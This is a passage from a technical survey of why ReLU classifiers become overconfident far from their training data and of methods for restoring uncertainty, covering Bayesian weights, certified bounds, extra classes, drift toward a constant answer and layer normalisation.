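Far from the data, a regression network's linear extrapolation usually gives the wrong number. In a classifier, linear extrapolation also produces certainty, because the softmax turns a steadily growing lead in the logits into a probability that approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction. Several researchers then tried to keep confidence, the largest softmax probability, low where a classifier has no data. With K classes, confidence ranges from 1/K, when all classes are equally likely, to 1.

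### The confidence theorem

On each linear region, a ReLU classifier computes f(x) = Vx + a, where row vₖ of the matrix V corresponds to class k. Hein and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class whose softmax probability at tx tends to 1 as t grows.

By the ray lemma, the ray ends in a single region, where the logit of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ. Let k be the class with the largest slope vₖ·x. Another class l can tie with it only if (vₖ − vₗ)·x = 0. Because the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume, and there are only finitely many such surfaces. The words "almost every" exclude them. For any other x, the lead of class k over each rival grows in proportion to t. Its probability is

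1 / (1 + Σ exp(fₗ(tx) − fₖ(tx))),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the sum vanishes and the probability tends to 1.

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. Suppose that in the last region on some ray, class A leads class B by 0.5t − 3, so that

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5t − 3)).

At t = 6 the gap is zero and the confidence in A is 0.5. At t = 20 the gap is 7 and the confidence is about 0.999. At t = 40 the confidence is about 4 parts in 100 million below 1. If the last region begins at t = 4, the classifier predicts B with 73% confidence there, switches to A at t = 6, and then becomes steadily more confident in A, though there may be no training examples anywhere on that stretch.

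The condition on identical rows rules out classes whose logits rise in parallel. If two classes shared the largest slope, the difference between their logits would stay constant and neither probability could approach 1. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. But if every unit in some layer is off throughout the last region on a ray, V is zero there, so all its rows are identical and the biases alone determine the confidence. Since the proof uses only the last region on each ray, such a region creates exceptions only for the rays that end in it.

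### Why rescaling the output does not help

A common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the gap in the example becomes 0.05t − 0.3, and the confidence reaches 99.9% at about t = 144 instead of t = 20. The confidence still tends to 1 as t grows, for any fixed T. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the inputs far from the data have high confidence.

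More elaborate uses of the softmax output have the same weakness. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, measure how far an input's softmax output lies from the mean output of correct predictions. On standard image datasets, this distance can help decide which predictions to pass to a human. But in an accurate network, the mean output for a class gives that class a probability near 1 and the rest near 0. Inputs very far from the training data produce nearly the same output, so the distance cannot distinguish them from correctly classified inputs.

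### Images stay within bounds

Theorem 3.1 applies to inputs scaled up without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To find how much scaling was needed in practice, Hein and colleagues trained networks on four datasets and multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 8.1 and 9.9 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). In all four cases, the certainty therefore began outside the range of valid images.

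The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the enlarged images after these were projected back into the valid range. The theorem does not explain this result, because the projection moves the input off its ray. At a factor of 28, about 96% of the pixel values exceed 1 and are cut back to 1, which leaves an almost white image. Networks can evidently be certain about meaningless images within the valid range, but the linear tail has not been shown to be the cause. They are also not always certain there. On noise that had not been enlarged, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 83%, compared with 95% on its own test images. The next section covers evidence that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs.

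The theorem applies most directly to inputs without a natural limit, such as the numbers in a patient's record.

### Units that respond only near the data

A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem by using units that respond only in the neighbourhood of particular inputs. Its logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ αₖⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²),

where the xⱼ are the training inputs, the αₖⱼ are learned weights and γ controls how quickly the response fades. Far from every training input all the exponentials are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability near 1/K.

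Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these totals. Two logits can then differ by at most A exp(−γr²), and every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is sufficient.

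This guarantee requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on straight-line distance between inputs, which *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) describes as a relatively bad way to compare images. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can move it far by this measure without changing what it shows. The guarantee in this form also requires the network to compute one term for every training example. Hein and colleagues described proving something similar for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

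### Training for low confidence on noise

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) keeps the ReLU architecture and changes the training. It fills half of each training batch with noise images and adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the network's confidence on them. The penalty is lowest when all classes have equal probability. The noise images are made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

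Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) alters each noise image before applying the penalty. It uses 40 optimisation steps to search for the change, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that most raises the network's confidence. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 in these early experiments. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a completely uncertain network would have a confidence of 10%.

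| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA made the network less confident on noise, but a small, deliberate change to the noise restored almost complete certainty. ACET prevented this, even when the search for such a change took 200 steps at test time instead of 40. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.9% with standard training and with CEDA and 8.4% with ACET. Neither affected confidence on photographs of other objects, which resemble the training images much more than noise does. The pattern was similar for the digit classifiers, whose average confidence on images of letters fell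 only from 82% to 75% with ACET.

Both methods change the weights but not the architecture, so Theorem 3.1 still applies to the trained networks. In most cases, though, networks trained with ACET became certain only farther from the data. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on the digits. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

### Weighing two densities

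Meinke and Hein gave the first guarantee of low confidence for a ReLU classifier, by adding two models that estimate how common an input is. One estimates its density p_in(x) among the training images, and the other its density p_out(x) in a large collection of miscellaneous images. If q(k|x) is the ReLU network's own softmax probability, the combined classifier uses

p(k|x) = [p_in(x) q(k|x) + p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)].

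The densities p_in and p_out are each a sum of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so p_out is much larger than p_in far from the data. The predicted probabilities for the K classes therefore approach 1/K there, however high the ReLU network's own confidence is.

Suppose p_in and p_out are one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations 1 and 2. The ratio p_in/p_out at distance d from the centre is then 2 exp(−3d²/8), which is about 0.005 at d = 4. With ten classes, the combined confidence there is at most 10.4%, even if q is exactly 1 for some class. Meinke and Hein derive a general formula for the distance at which the confidence must be close to 1/K. The ray lemma cannot provide such a formula for an ordinary network.

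They also derive an upper limit on confidence anywhere in a ball around a given input. Around 200 images of pure noise, they found the largest ball in which their classifier's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times 1/K, then searched the same balls for inputs that would fool other methods. On CIFAR-10 the search nearly always succeeded against seven of the nine alternatives, and in nine cases out of ten against an eighth. Only the ninth, ACET, resisted it. One of the methods that failed was outlier exposure, which resembles CEDA but trains on a large collection of real images instead of noise.

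Using the two densities raised the error from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. The method also needs a collection of miscellaneous images. Its main weakness is that Gaussians describe photographs too crudely to separate one kind from another. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested the method's guarantees on small changes to photographs, letters and even noise, and found them vacuous in every case.

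### Certified doubt near the data

Bitterwolf and colleagues wanted to guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar photographs, which lie much closer to the training data than enlarged noise does. They used interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the differences between the logits, and these give an upper limit on the confidence for every image in a small neighbourhood. They trained the network to keep that limit low on miscellaneous images.

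One CIFAR-10 classifier was certified to have at most 22.7% confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten classes, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.01. A digit classifier trained this way had an average confidence of 27% on letters it had never seen, compared with 92% for a standard network and 75% for one trained with ACET.

The strictest version of the method did badly on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, the AUC fell from 84% with standard training to 70%. Some of the miscellaneous training images belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and low confidence on them could be guaranteed only by lowering confidence on familiar images too. Requiring the guarantee for only the easiest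 80% of the miscellaneous images raised the AUC to 86%. Interval bounds also become loose in deep networks, which restricts the method to fairly shallow ones.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed this restriction by splitting the work between two networks. A small one estimates the probability p_in that an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any depth supplies the class probabilities q(k|x). The combined output is

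p(k|x) = p_in q(k|x) + (1 − p_in)/K.

A certified upper limit on p_in gives a limit on the confidence whatever the classifier does, so only the small network needs interval bounds.

They also use the linear tail of a ReLU network to make the classifier uncertain far from its data. The small network computes a score g(x) and sets p_in = 1/(1 + e^−g). Its last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, and training forces all the weights from those units to g to be negative. Far along a ray, each unit's output is linear and cannot slope downwards, because it would eventually fall below zero. If at least one unit keeps rising, g tends to minus infinity, p_in tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K. The researchers found that at least one unit kept rising in every case they checked.

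On CIFAR-10 the combined system was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for a standard network and about 87% for retrained versions of the earlier certified method. Its AUC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 98.3%. Under worst-case changes of up to 0.01 per pixel to every house number, the AUC was guaranteed to be at least 53.3%. That is little better than guessing, but an attack drove the standard network's AUC down to 0.3%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier the corresponding guarantee was 19.7%. So the certificate is weak near the data, but the system has a complete guarantee far from the data with almost no loss of accuracy.

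### Uncertainty about the weights

The methods so far need examples of unfamiliar inputs or a separate measure of familiarity. A Bayesian neural network instead accounts for other weights that would have fitted the data about as well. It replaces the trained weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages the softmax outputs over that distribution. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses Gaussian distributions centred on the trained weights. Its experiments use the Laplace approximation, which obtains the variances from the curvature of the training objective. A weight has a small variance if small changes to it make the fit much worse.

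An uncertain slope makes the output more uncertain the farther one goes, because the distance multiplies any error in the slope. In the two-class example, let the slope of 0.5 be the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. At distance t the gap then has mean m = 0.5t − 3 and standard deviation 0.5t. For a normally distributed gap with variance v, the average probability is approximately

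P(A) ≈ S(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Both m and √v grow in proportion to t, so their ratio settles at a constant. The confidence at t = 20 is 75% instead of 99.9%, and it never exceeds about 83%.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this happens in any two-class ReLU network with Gaussian weights, under the same approximation. It is enough to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The confidence far away is then at most

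S(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)),

where μ is the vector of mean weights in that layer and λ is their smallest variance in any direction. The limit is below 1, but it can be very close to 1 if λ is small. The approximation never changes which of the two classes is more probable, so accuracy stays the same.

The paper's two-class experiments tested networks on noise images multiplied by 100. Standard networks were 99% to 100% confident on these images. Modelling uncertainty in the last layer reduced that confidence to 67.5% for networks trained on digits and to between 50% and 54% for those trained on the three photographic datasets. It also reduced confidence on familiar images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on the digits.

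The theorem does not apply to more than two classes, and the results there were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the digit classifier with last-layer uncertainty was still 99.9% confident, although Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data. A more thorough treatment of all the layers reduced the confidence to 55.6%, but it took about 150 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method and 1.2 seconds for a standard network.

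### Making the uncertainty grow faster

A Bayesian network's confidence settles above 1/K because the standard deviation of its output grows only as fast as the mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute this to the finite number of units. No new units switch on beyond the last bend, so no new sources of uncertainty appear.

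Their remedy is to add an infinite series of ReLU units that switch on one after another all the way to infinity, each with a random outgoing weight that averages zero. A unit that switches on at c contributes variance in proportion to (t − c)² at a later point t. Adding up the contributions of all the units between 0 and t gives

∫₀ᵗ (t − c)² dc = t³/3.

The standard deviation therefore grows like t^1.5, while the mean gap grows only like t. The ratio of the mean gap to the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, so the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. Nobody has to train or build these units, because their sum is a known Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. At prediction time, the method just adds random noise of the right variance to each logit.

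The following table applies the corrections to the example with gap 0.5t − 3. The last row adds 0.01t³/3 to the variance from the uncertain slope.

| Treatment | t = 20 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature T = 10 | 66.8% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertain slope | 75.1% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain slope and added units | 72.8% | 72.7% | 60.3% | 50% |

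Confidence can approach 50% slowly. With these settings it is still 51.1% at t = 100,000. In the experiments on real networks, however, confidence fell to its limit after fairly modest enlargement of the images.

The added variance is tiny near the data, so this construction preserves a network's accuracy but does little about unfamiliar inputs close to the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added similar units to the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training images than it does in pixel space. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images also accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for the digit classifier, but only from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. The best results came from tuning the variance on noise images, but this made confidence match accuracy slightly less well on familiar images.

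### A class that outgrows the others

A simpler idea is to add a class for "none of the above" and train it on miscellaneous images. With an ordinary logit, this class has a linear tail like all the others, and on a given ray any of them may have the largest slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, make the extra class win by squaring its inputs. If G(x) is the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer, the extra logit is

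w₁G₁(x)² + ⋯ + w_dG_d(x)² + b, with every wⱼ positive.

Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most linearly in t. The extra logit grows quadratically as long as some component of G keeps growing, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The distance at which the extra class takes over depends on the learned weights. If the leading ordinary logit is 0.5t and the extra one is 0.01t² − 5, the extra class overtakes the ordinary one only at about t = 59. At t = 20, the ordinary logit is still higher by 11, and the ordinary class has a confidence above 99.99%. The theorem gives no upper limit on this distance, so performance closer to the data depends on the training images.

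Rashid and colleagues tested both ranges. For the far range, they used noise images either multiplied by 10,000 or moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The table covers networks trained from scratch and shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Enlarged noise, CIFAR-10 | Other images, CIFAR-10 | Other images, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
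| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Gaussian densities on the last hidden layer | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared inputs | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The "other images" were photographs from other datasets and two kinds of noise. Squaring the inputs made almost no difference on these, since an ordinary extra class did about as well. The improvement over a standard network came from training on 300,000 miscellaneous images. Squaring mattered only very far from the data, where the ordinary extra class was unreliable from one training run to the next. Outlier exposure worked moderately well on realistic images and not at all far away, while the Gaussian densities showed the opposite pattern, so success in one range is poor evidence of success in the other.

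Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded and so prevents confidence from reaching 1 in the limit. But bounded logits can still produce very high confidence, and in the two-class example a logit gap of 7 is enough for 99.9%.

### Doubt does not supply the answer

Low confidence is useful when it can trigger a fallback. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention calling in a human or switching the system to a safe state. If a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number, none of its classes is correct, so equal probabilities are the best output.

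Other unfamiliar inputs do have a correct answer, such as a photo of a dog in strange light. If the classifier calls the dog a cat with 99% confidence, a correction may reduce that confidence to 11%. The lower figure is a good reason to ask someone else, but it gives almost no information about which class is right. Most of the methods are designed to leave the ranking of the classes unchanged. Meinke and Hein's formula, for instance, adds the same amount, p_out(x)/K, to every class, and weight uncertainty preserves the ranking when there are only two classes. Keeping the ranking protects accuracy on familiar images, but it also means that a classifier that has to answer will repeat every mistake on unfamiliar ones.

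## Why do many deep networks drift towards a constant answer instead?

The confidence theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size often make a classifier less certain. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had observed that softmax confidence tends to be lower on off-distribution inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that this is one case of a wider pattern, in which a network's outputs often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input.

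They call that answer the optimal constant solution (OCS). For training answers y₁, …, y_N and a loss function ℒ, it is the single output c that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℒ(c, yᵢ).

The OCS depends on the loss. With squared error it is the mean of the training answers, so if the people in a training set are 20, 30 and 70 years old, the OCS of an age-predicting network is 40. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the OCS assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes. For networks that output a mean and a standard deviation and are trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the OCS is the mean and standard deviation of all the training answers. For the three ages these are 40 and about 22, and that standard deviation is much larger than would be appropriate for a clear photograph of one person.

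### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They tested each model on inputs that differed from its training data, such as small photographs with added noise, blurred pictures of faces, sketches or clip art of objects instead of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

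To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple second classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and a score of 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured how far each output was from the OCS, and averaged these distances over the test set. Measuring the outputs one by one matters because a network that was 99% sure of a random class for every image would have an average output close to the OCS, even though every prediction was far from it.

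Outputs tended to be closer to the OCS on test sets with higher OOD scores, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. In the models with a Gaussian loss, the predicted standard deviation rose as the inputs became less familiar. This is evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar inputs simply produce smaller outputs, which might otherwise seem plausible because logits near zero give equal probabilities.

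The evidence has two weaknesses. The OOD score counts any detectable difference, including harmless ones. For example, a test set containing only the training images that share one feature would score highly, although the network would probably handle it well. The second weakness concerns the Amazon reviews, the study's only text dataset and the only one tested with a transformer. Kang and colleagues kept only the off-distribution reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the OCS.

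The drift can also stop far short of the OCS. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the previous section was less confident on house numbers and noise than on its own test images, but its average confidence was still at least 80%, compared with 10% at the OCS.

### How the input's signal fades

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how a trained network's weights act on unfamiliar features, where features are the numbers each layer passes to the next. A trained weight matrix is often approximately low-rank, meaning that it has a strong effect in only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly in those directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1 stretches a familiar feature vector, (1, 0), to length 3 but shrinks an unfamiliar one, (0, 1), to length 0.1. A partial mismatch has a similar effect if it recurs across layers.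 If an input's features shrink by 40% relative to a familiar input's at each of five layers, they end up at less than 8% of the familiar size. As the features shrink, the output increasingly depends on the biases, which are the same for every input.

The team checked each step on rotated digits and noisy photographs:

- The product of weights and features shrank in the later layers as the rotation or noise increased, and it shrank more the deeper the layer.
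- A smaller share of the features' length lay in the directions to which the next weight matrix responds most strongly.
- When they set the features of a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the OCS.

The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. They also appeared in small networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which uses averages over many inputs) and with neither, so normalisation does not cause the drift.

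Other work supports parts of this account. Rangamani and Unal (2026) show in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* that, in several layers of a trained regression network, the features can become confined to a subspace of the same dimension as the target, and the weights can align with that subspace. They also investigate whether this requires weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Kang and colleagues used no weight decay on three of their eight datasets and still report a consistent trend, so weight decay is probably not essential to the drift. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and compared inputs by how they affect its weights, as the NTK does. Digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but digits 5 to 9, which the network had not seen in training, remained mixed.

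Outputs do not drift towards the OCS when an unfamiliar input strongly activates the features the network has learned. Kang and colleagues altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, which nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the outputs moved away from the OCS, and the features were larger than normal in every layer. The same happened when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved the outputs towards the OCS. Predicting which way an output will move therefore requires knowing what the network responds to, as well as how unfamiliar the input is.

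### What the theorem assumes

Kang and colleagues support this mechanism with a theorem about a simpler network, which has ReLU units, no biases and a single output f(x) that separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Training uses the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)) and infinitely small steps. Every input has length at most 1.

Earlier results show that this kind of training favours the smallest weights that still separate the training examples by a sufficient margin. In a deep and wide enough network, every weight matrix is then nearly rank one, so it responds almost entirely to one direction. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the features of unfamiliar inputs in any one layer have an average component of at most ε along that direction, the average output size is at most a constant times the sum of ε and a remainder.

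This result assumes that unfamiliar features miss the favoured direction, which Kang and colleagues offer as a hypothesis supported by their measurements. Even when ε is zero, the remainder does not vanish, so the output need not be zero.

The theorem does not conflict with the linear tail in the ray lemma, because it applies only to inputs of limited length. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(tx) = t f(x) for every positive t. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 produces an output of 0.01, the same input enlarged 10,000 times produces an output of 100, but the theorem excludes inputs that long.

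If a network's only bias is added to its output, that bias is the value that remains when the signal disappears. A further result is that training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples that the network separates least decisively. For the exponential loss, if a share p of the labels are positive, the OCS is ½ log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.6 this is 0.203, close to the average label of 0.2. The bias can therefore approximate the OCS if the margin points contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, but the proof does not guarantee that they do.

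### Choosing what the network falls back on

If the OCS corresponds to a cautious action, the drift can make a system safer. Kang and colleagues tested this with selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. With probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only if p is above 80%.

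One system learned to predict the reward for each action, using squared error, and then took the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

while abstaining always earns 0. As the predictions approach these averages, the system should abstain. The other system was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy to name the best action. On training images the best action is always the correct class and never abstention, so its OCS gives abstention a probability of zero.

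On four image datasets, the systems trained with the two losses earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting system abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The reward-predicting system also earned more than the classifier by a growing margin, and its rewards were fairly close to those of a reference system that Kang and colleagues calibrated on the unfamiliar images.

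The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline, however, because a designer who knew the rewards could have made it abstain whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The reference system was a calibrated version of that. Kang and colleagues do not claim to have the best method.

The fallback is also cautious only if caution is the best choice, under the training distribution, for a system that can't see the image. Suppose one class makes up 85% of the training images. Always naming that class earns an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25, which is better than abstaining. A reward-predicting system would then drift towards naming it on unfamiliar images, even if it were rare among them.

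### How one normalisation layer limits the output

Normalisation changes what happens to very large inputs, although it does not cause the drift. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The normalised vector of a layer with m units is never longer than √m. The output of any finite network whose entire signal passes through such a layer therefore has an upper limit, which depends on the weights.

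*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* derives a limit that depends on the training data. It studies the expected output of infinitely wide, fully connected networks in the NTK regime, averaged over random starting weights. It proves (Theorem 3.1) that, without normalisation, some training sets make the expected output of a ReLU network grow without limit. The proof constructs such a set from inputs that all lie within 90 degrees of one another. Not every training set has this effect. If all the answers are zero, for example, the expected output is zero everywhere.

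With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the kernel value K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. A limit on the output follows from the NTK formula for the trained network. No kernel value between x and a training input can exceed C either. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H, multiplying a vector by H⁻¹ lengthens it by a factor of at most 1/λ. With n training examples whose answers are no larger than Y in size, the expected output is therefore at most

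nCY/λ

at every input, however distant. The paper gives the limit as n√(CY/λ), which cannot be right in general, because multiplying every training answer by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 but that formula by only 10. The conclusion that a finite limit exists is unaffected. The limit can be very loose, since two nearly identical training inputs make λ tiny.

Proposition 3.4 shows that the guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, not only on whether the network fits its data and contains a normalisation layer. Every network with layer normalisation that minimises the training loss has bounded outputs, but no single bound covers them all. This is because, as in the worked example, the outgoing weight of a unit that is off on every training example can take any value without changing the loss.

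### What the limit is worth in practice

The paper's first experiments fit networks to a line, a parabola and a sine wave, each with one input. Outside the data, networks without normalisation continued the trend at its edge, while those with one or more normalisation layers soon levelled off, wherever those layers were placed. Levelling off prevented extreme outputs but gave the wrong predictions for the straight line.

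The second experiment used 45,730 proteins, each described by nine physical and chemical measurements. The networks had to predict a measure of structural difference from these measurements. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and were tested on larger ones. The table gives R-squared for both groups.

| Method | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
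| Network with layer normalisation (three versions) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (a sum of decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalisation made more extreme predictions, and its errors grew fastest as the proteins got larger. But bounded outputs cannot fully explain the improvement. XGBoost's outputs were also bounded, because ordinary decision trees predict a constant beyond their last split, yet it did worst on the larger proteins.

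In the third experiment, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. They trained on four of the dataset's ethnic categories and were tested on the fifth, "Others". R-squared fell from 0.68 to 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer, and from 0.66 to 0.42 with normalisation before both. Normalising only before the second layer helped less, but was still clearly better than not normalising. The theorem does not directly explain this result, because faces from another group are not obviously larger inputs than the training faces.

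### Two senses of "far"

An input can be far from the training data because it is larger in magnitude or because it differs in kind at a similar magnitude. The linear tail describes the first case, where the direction stays fixed and the length grows. The drift towards the OCS mostly concerns the second, where the direction changes and the length stays roughly the same.

Both can occur in the same network. Suppose a classifier's logit gap between two classes is 8(v·x), where v is a unit vector, and the training inputs are v and −v. The gap is 8 at v and −8 at −v, so the network is 99.97% confident on each. The classes are equally common, so the OCS is 50% for each class.

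A random input of length 1 with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph has, typically has a component along v of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The gap is then about 0.14 and the confidence about 54%, close to the OCS. If the same input is enlarged 100 times, the gap is about 14 and the confidence exceeds 99.999%. The original input gives an answer near the OCS because it has so many coordinates. With only two, a random input of length 1 has a typical component of 0.71 along v, and the network is already more than 99% confident.

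The tail slope in an unfamiliar direction is often small but not zero. The biases dominate the output at ordinary input lengths, until the input is long enough for the slope to dominate.

The same reasoning appears in NTK theory. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies very deep, infinitely wide networks whose inputs all have the same length, so that they can differ only in kind. It compares them with a simple kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and ¼ for any two different ones. With this kernel, every new input is equally similar to all n training inputs, and regression gives them all the same prediction:

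(y₁ + ⋯ + yₙ)/(n + 3).

With 1,000 examples this is 99.7% of the mean training answer, which is the OCS for squared error.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* offers a related explanation of Kang and colleagues' results. When inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel is nearly constant until the inputs become quite large. Most pairs of training inputs are also nearly perpendicular, which makes the condition behind Theorem 3.1 unlikely to hold. Near-perpendicularity is a better description of random vectors than of raw photographs. Two images of independent random pixels between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because no pixel is negative. Subtracting the average image brings the similarity close to zero for random pixels, but real photographs still share much of their structure.

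Rocha and colleagues also reconcile divergence with drift towards a constant by pointing to the number of inputs, normalisation and the type of output. They note that a softmax output cannot diverge. This is true of the probabilities, but by the confidence theorem they can still approach certainty instead of the OCS. Rocha and colleagues warn that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a diverging output because it arouses less suspicion.

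Normalisation has two opposing effects. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when a layer's inputs vary widely, each normalisation layer lowers the maximum rate at which the output can change with the input. This is why outputs level off far from the training data. But dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the features, which could restore the size that features of unfamiliar inputs have lost. Kang and colleagues still found the same drift with layer normalisation, possibly because rescaling does not correct the features' direction, so the next weight matrix shrinks them again.

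The following table gives the behaviour to expect from ReLU networks. The entries for large inputs follow from the theorems or, for layer normalisation, from the limit on the normalised vector. The entries for unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size are tendencies seen in experiments or in the example above.

| Number of inputs | Layer normalisation | Output | Much larger inputs | Unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size |
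|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | No | A number | Straight line, usually with growing error | Continues the trend at the edge of the data |
| Few | No | Class probabilities | Near certainty in almost every direction | Often confident, except near a class boundary |
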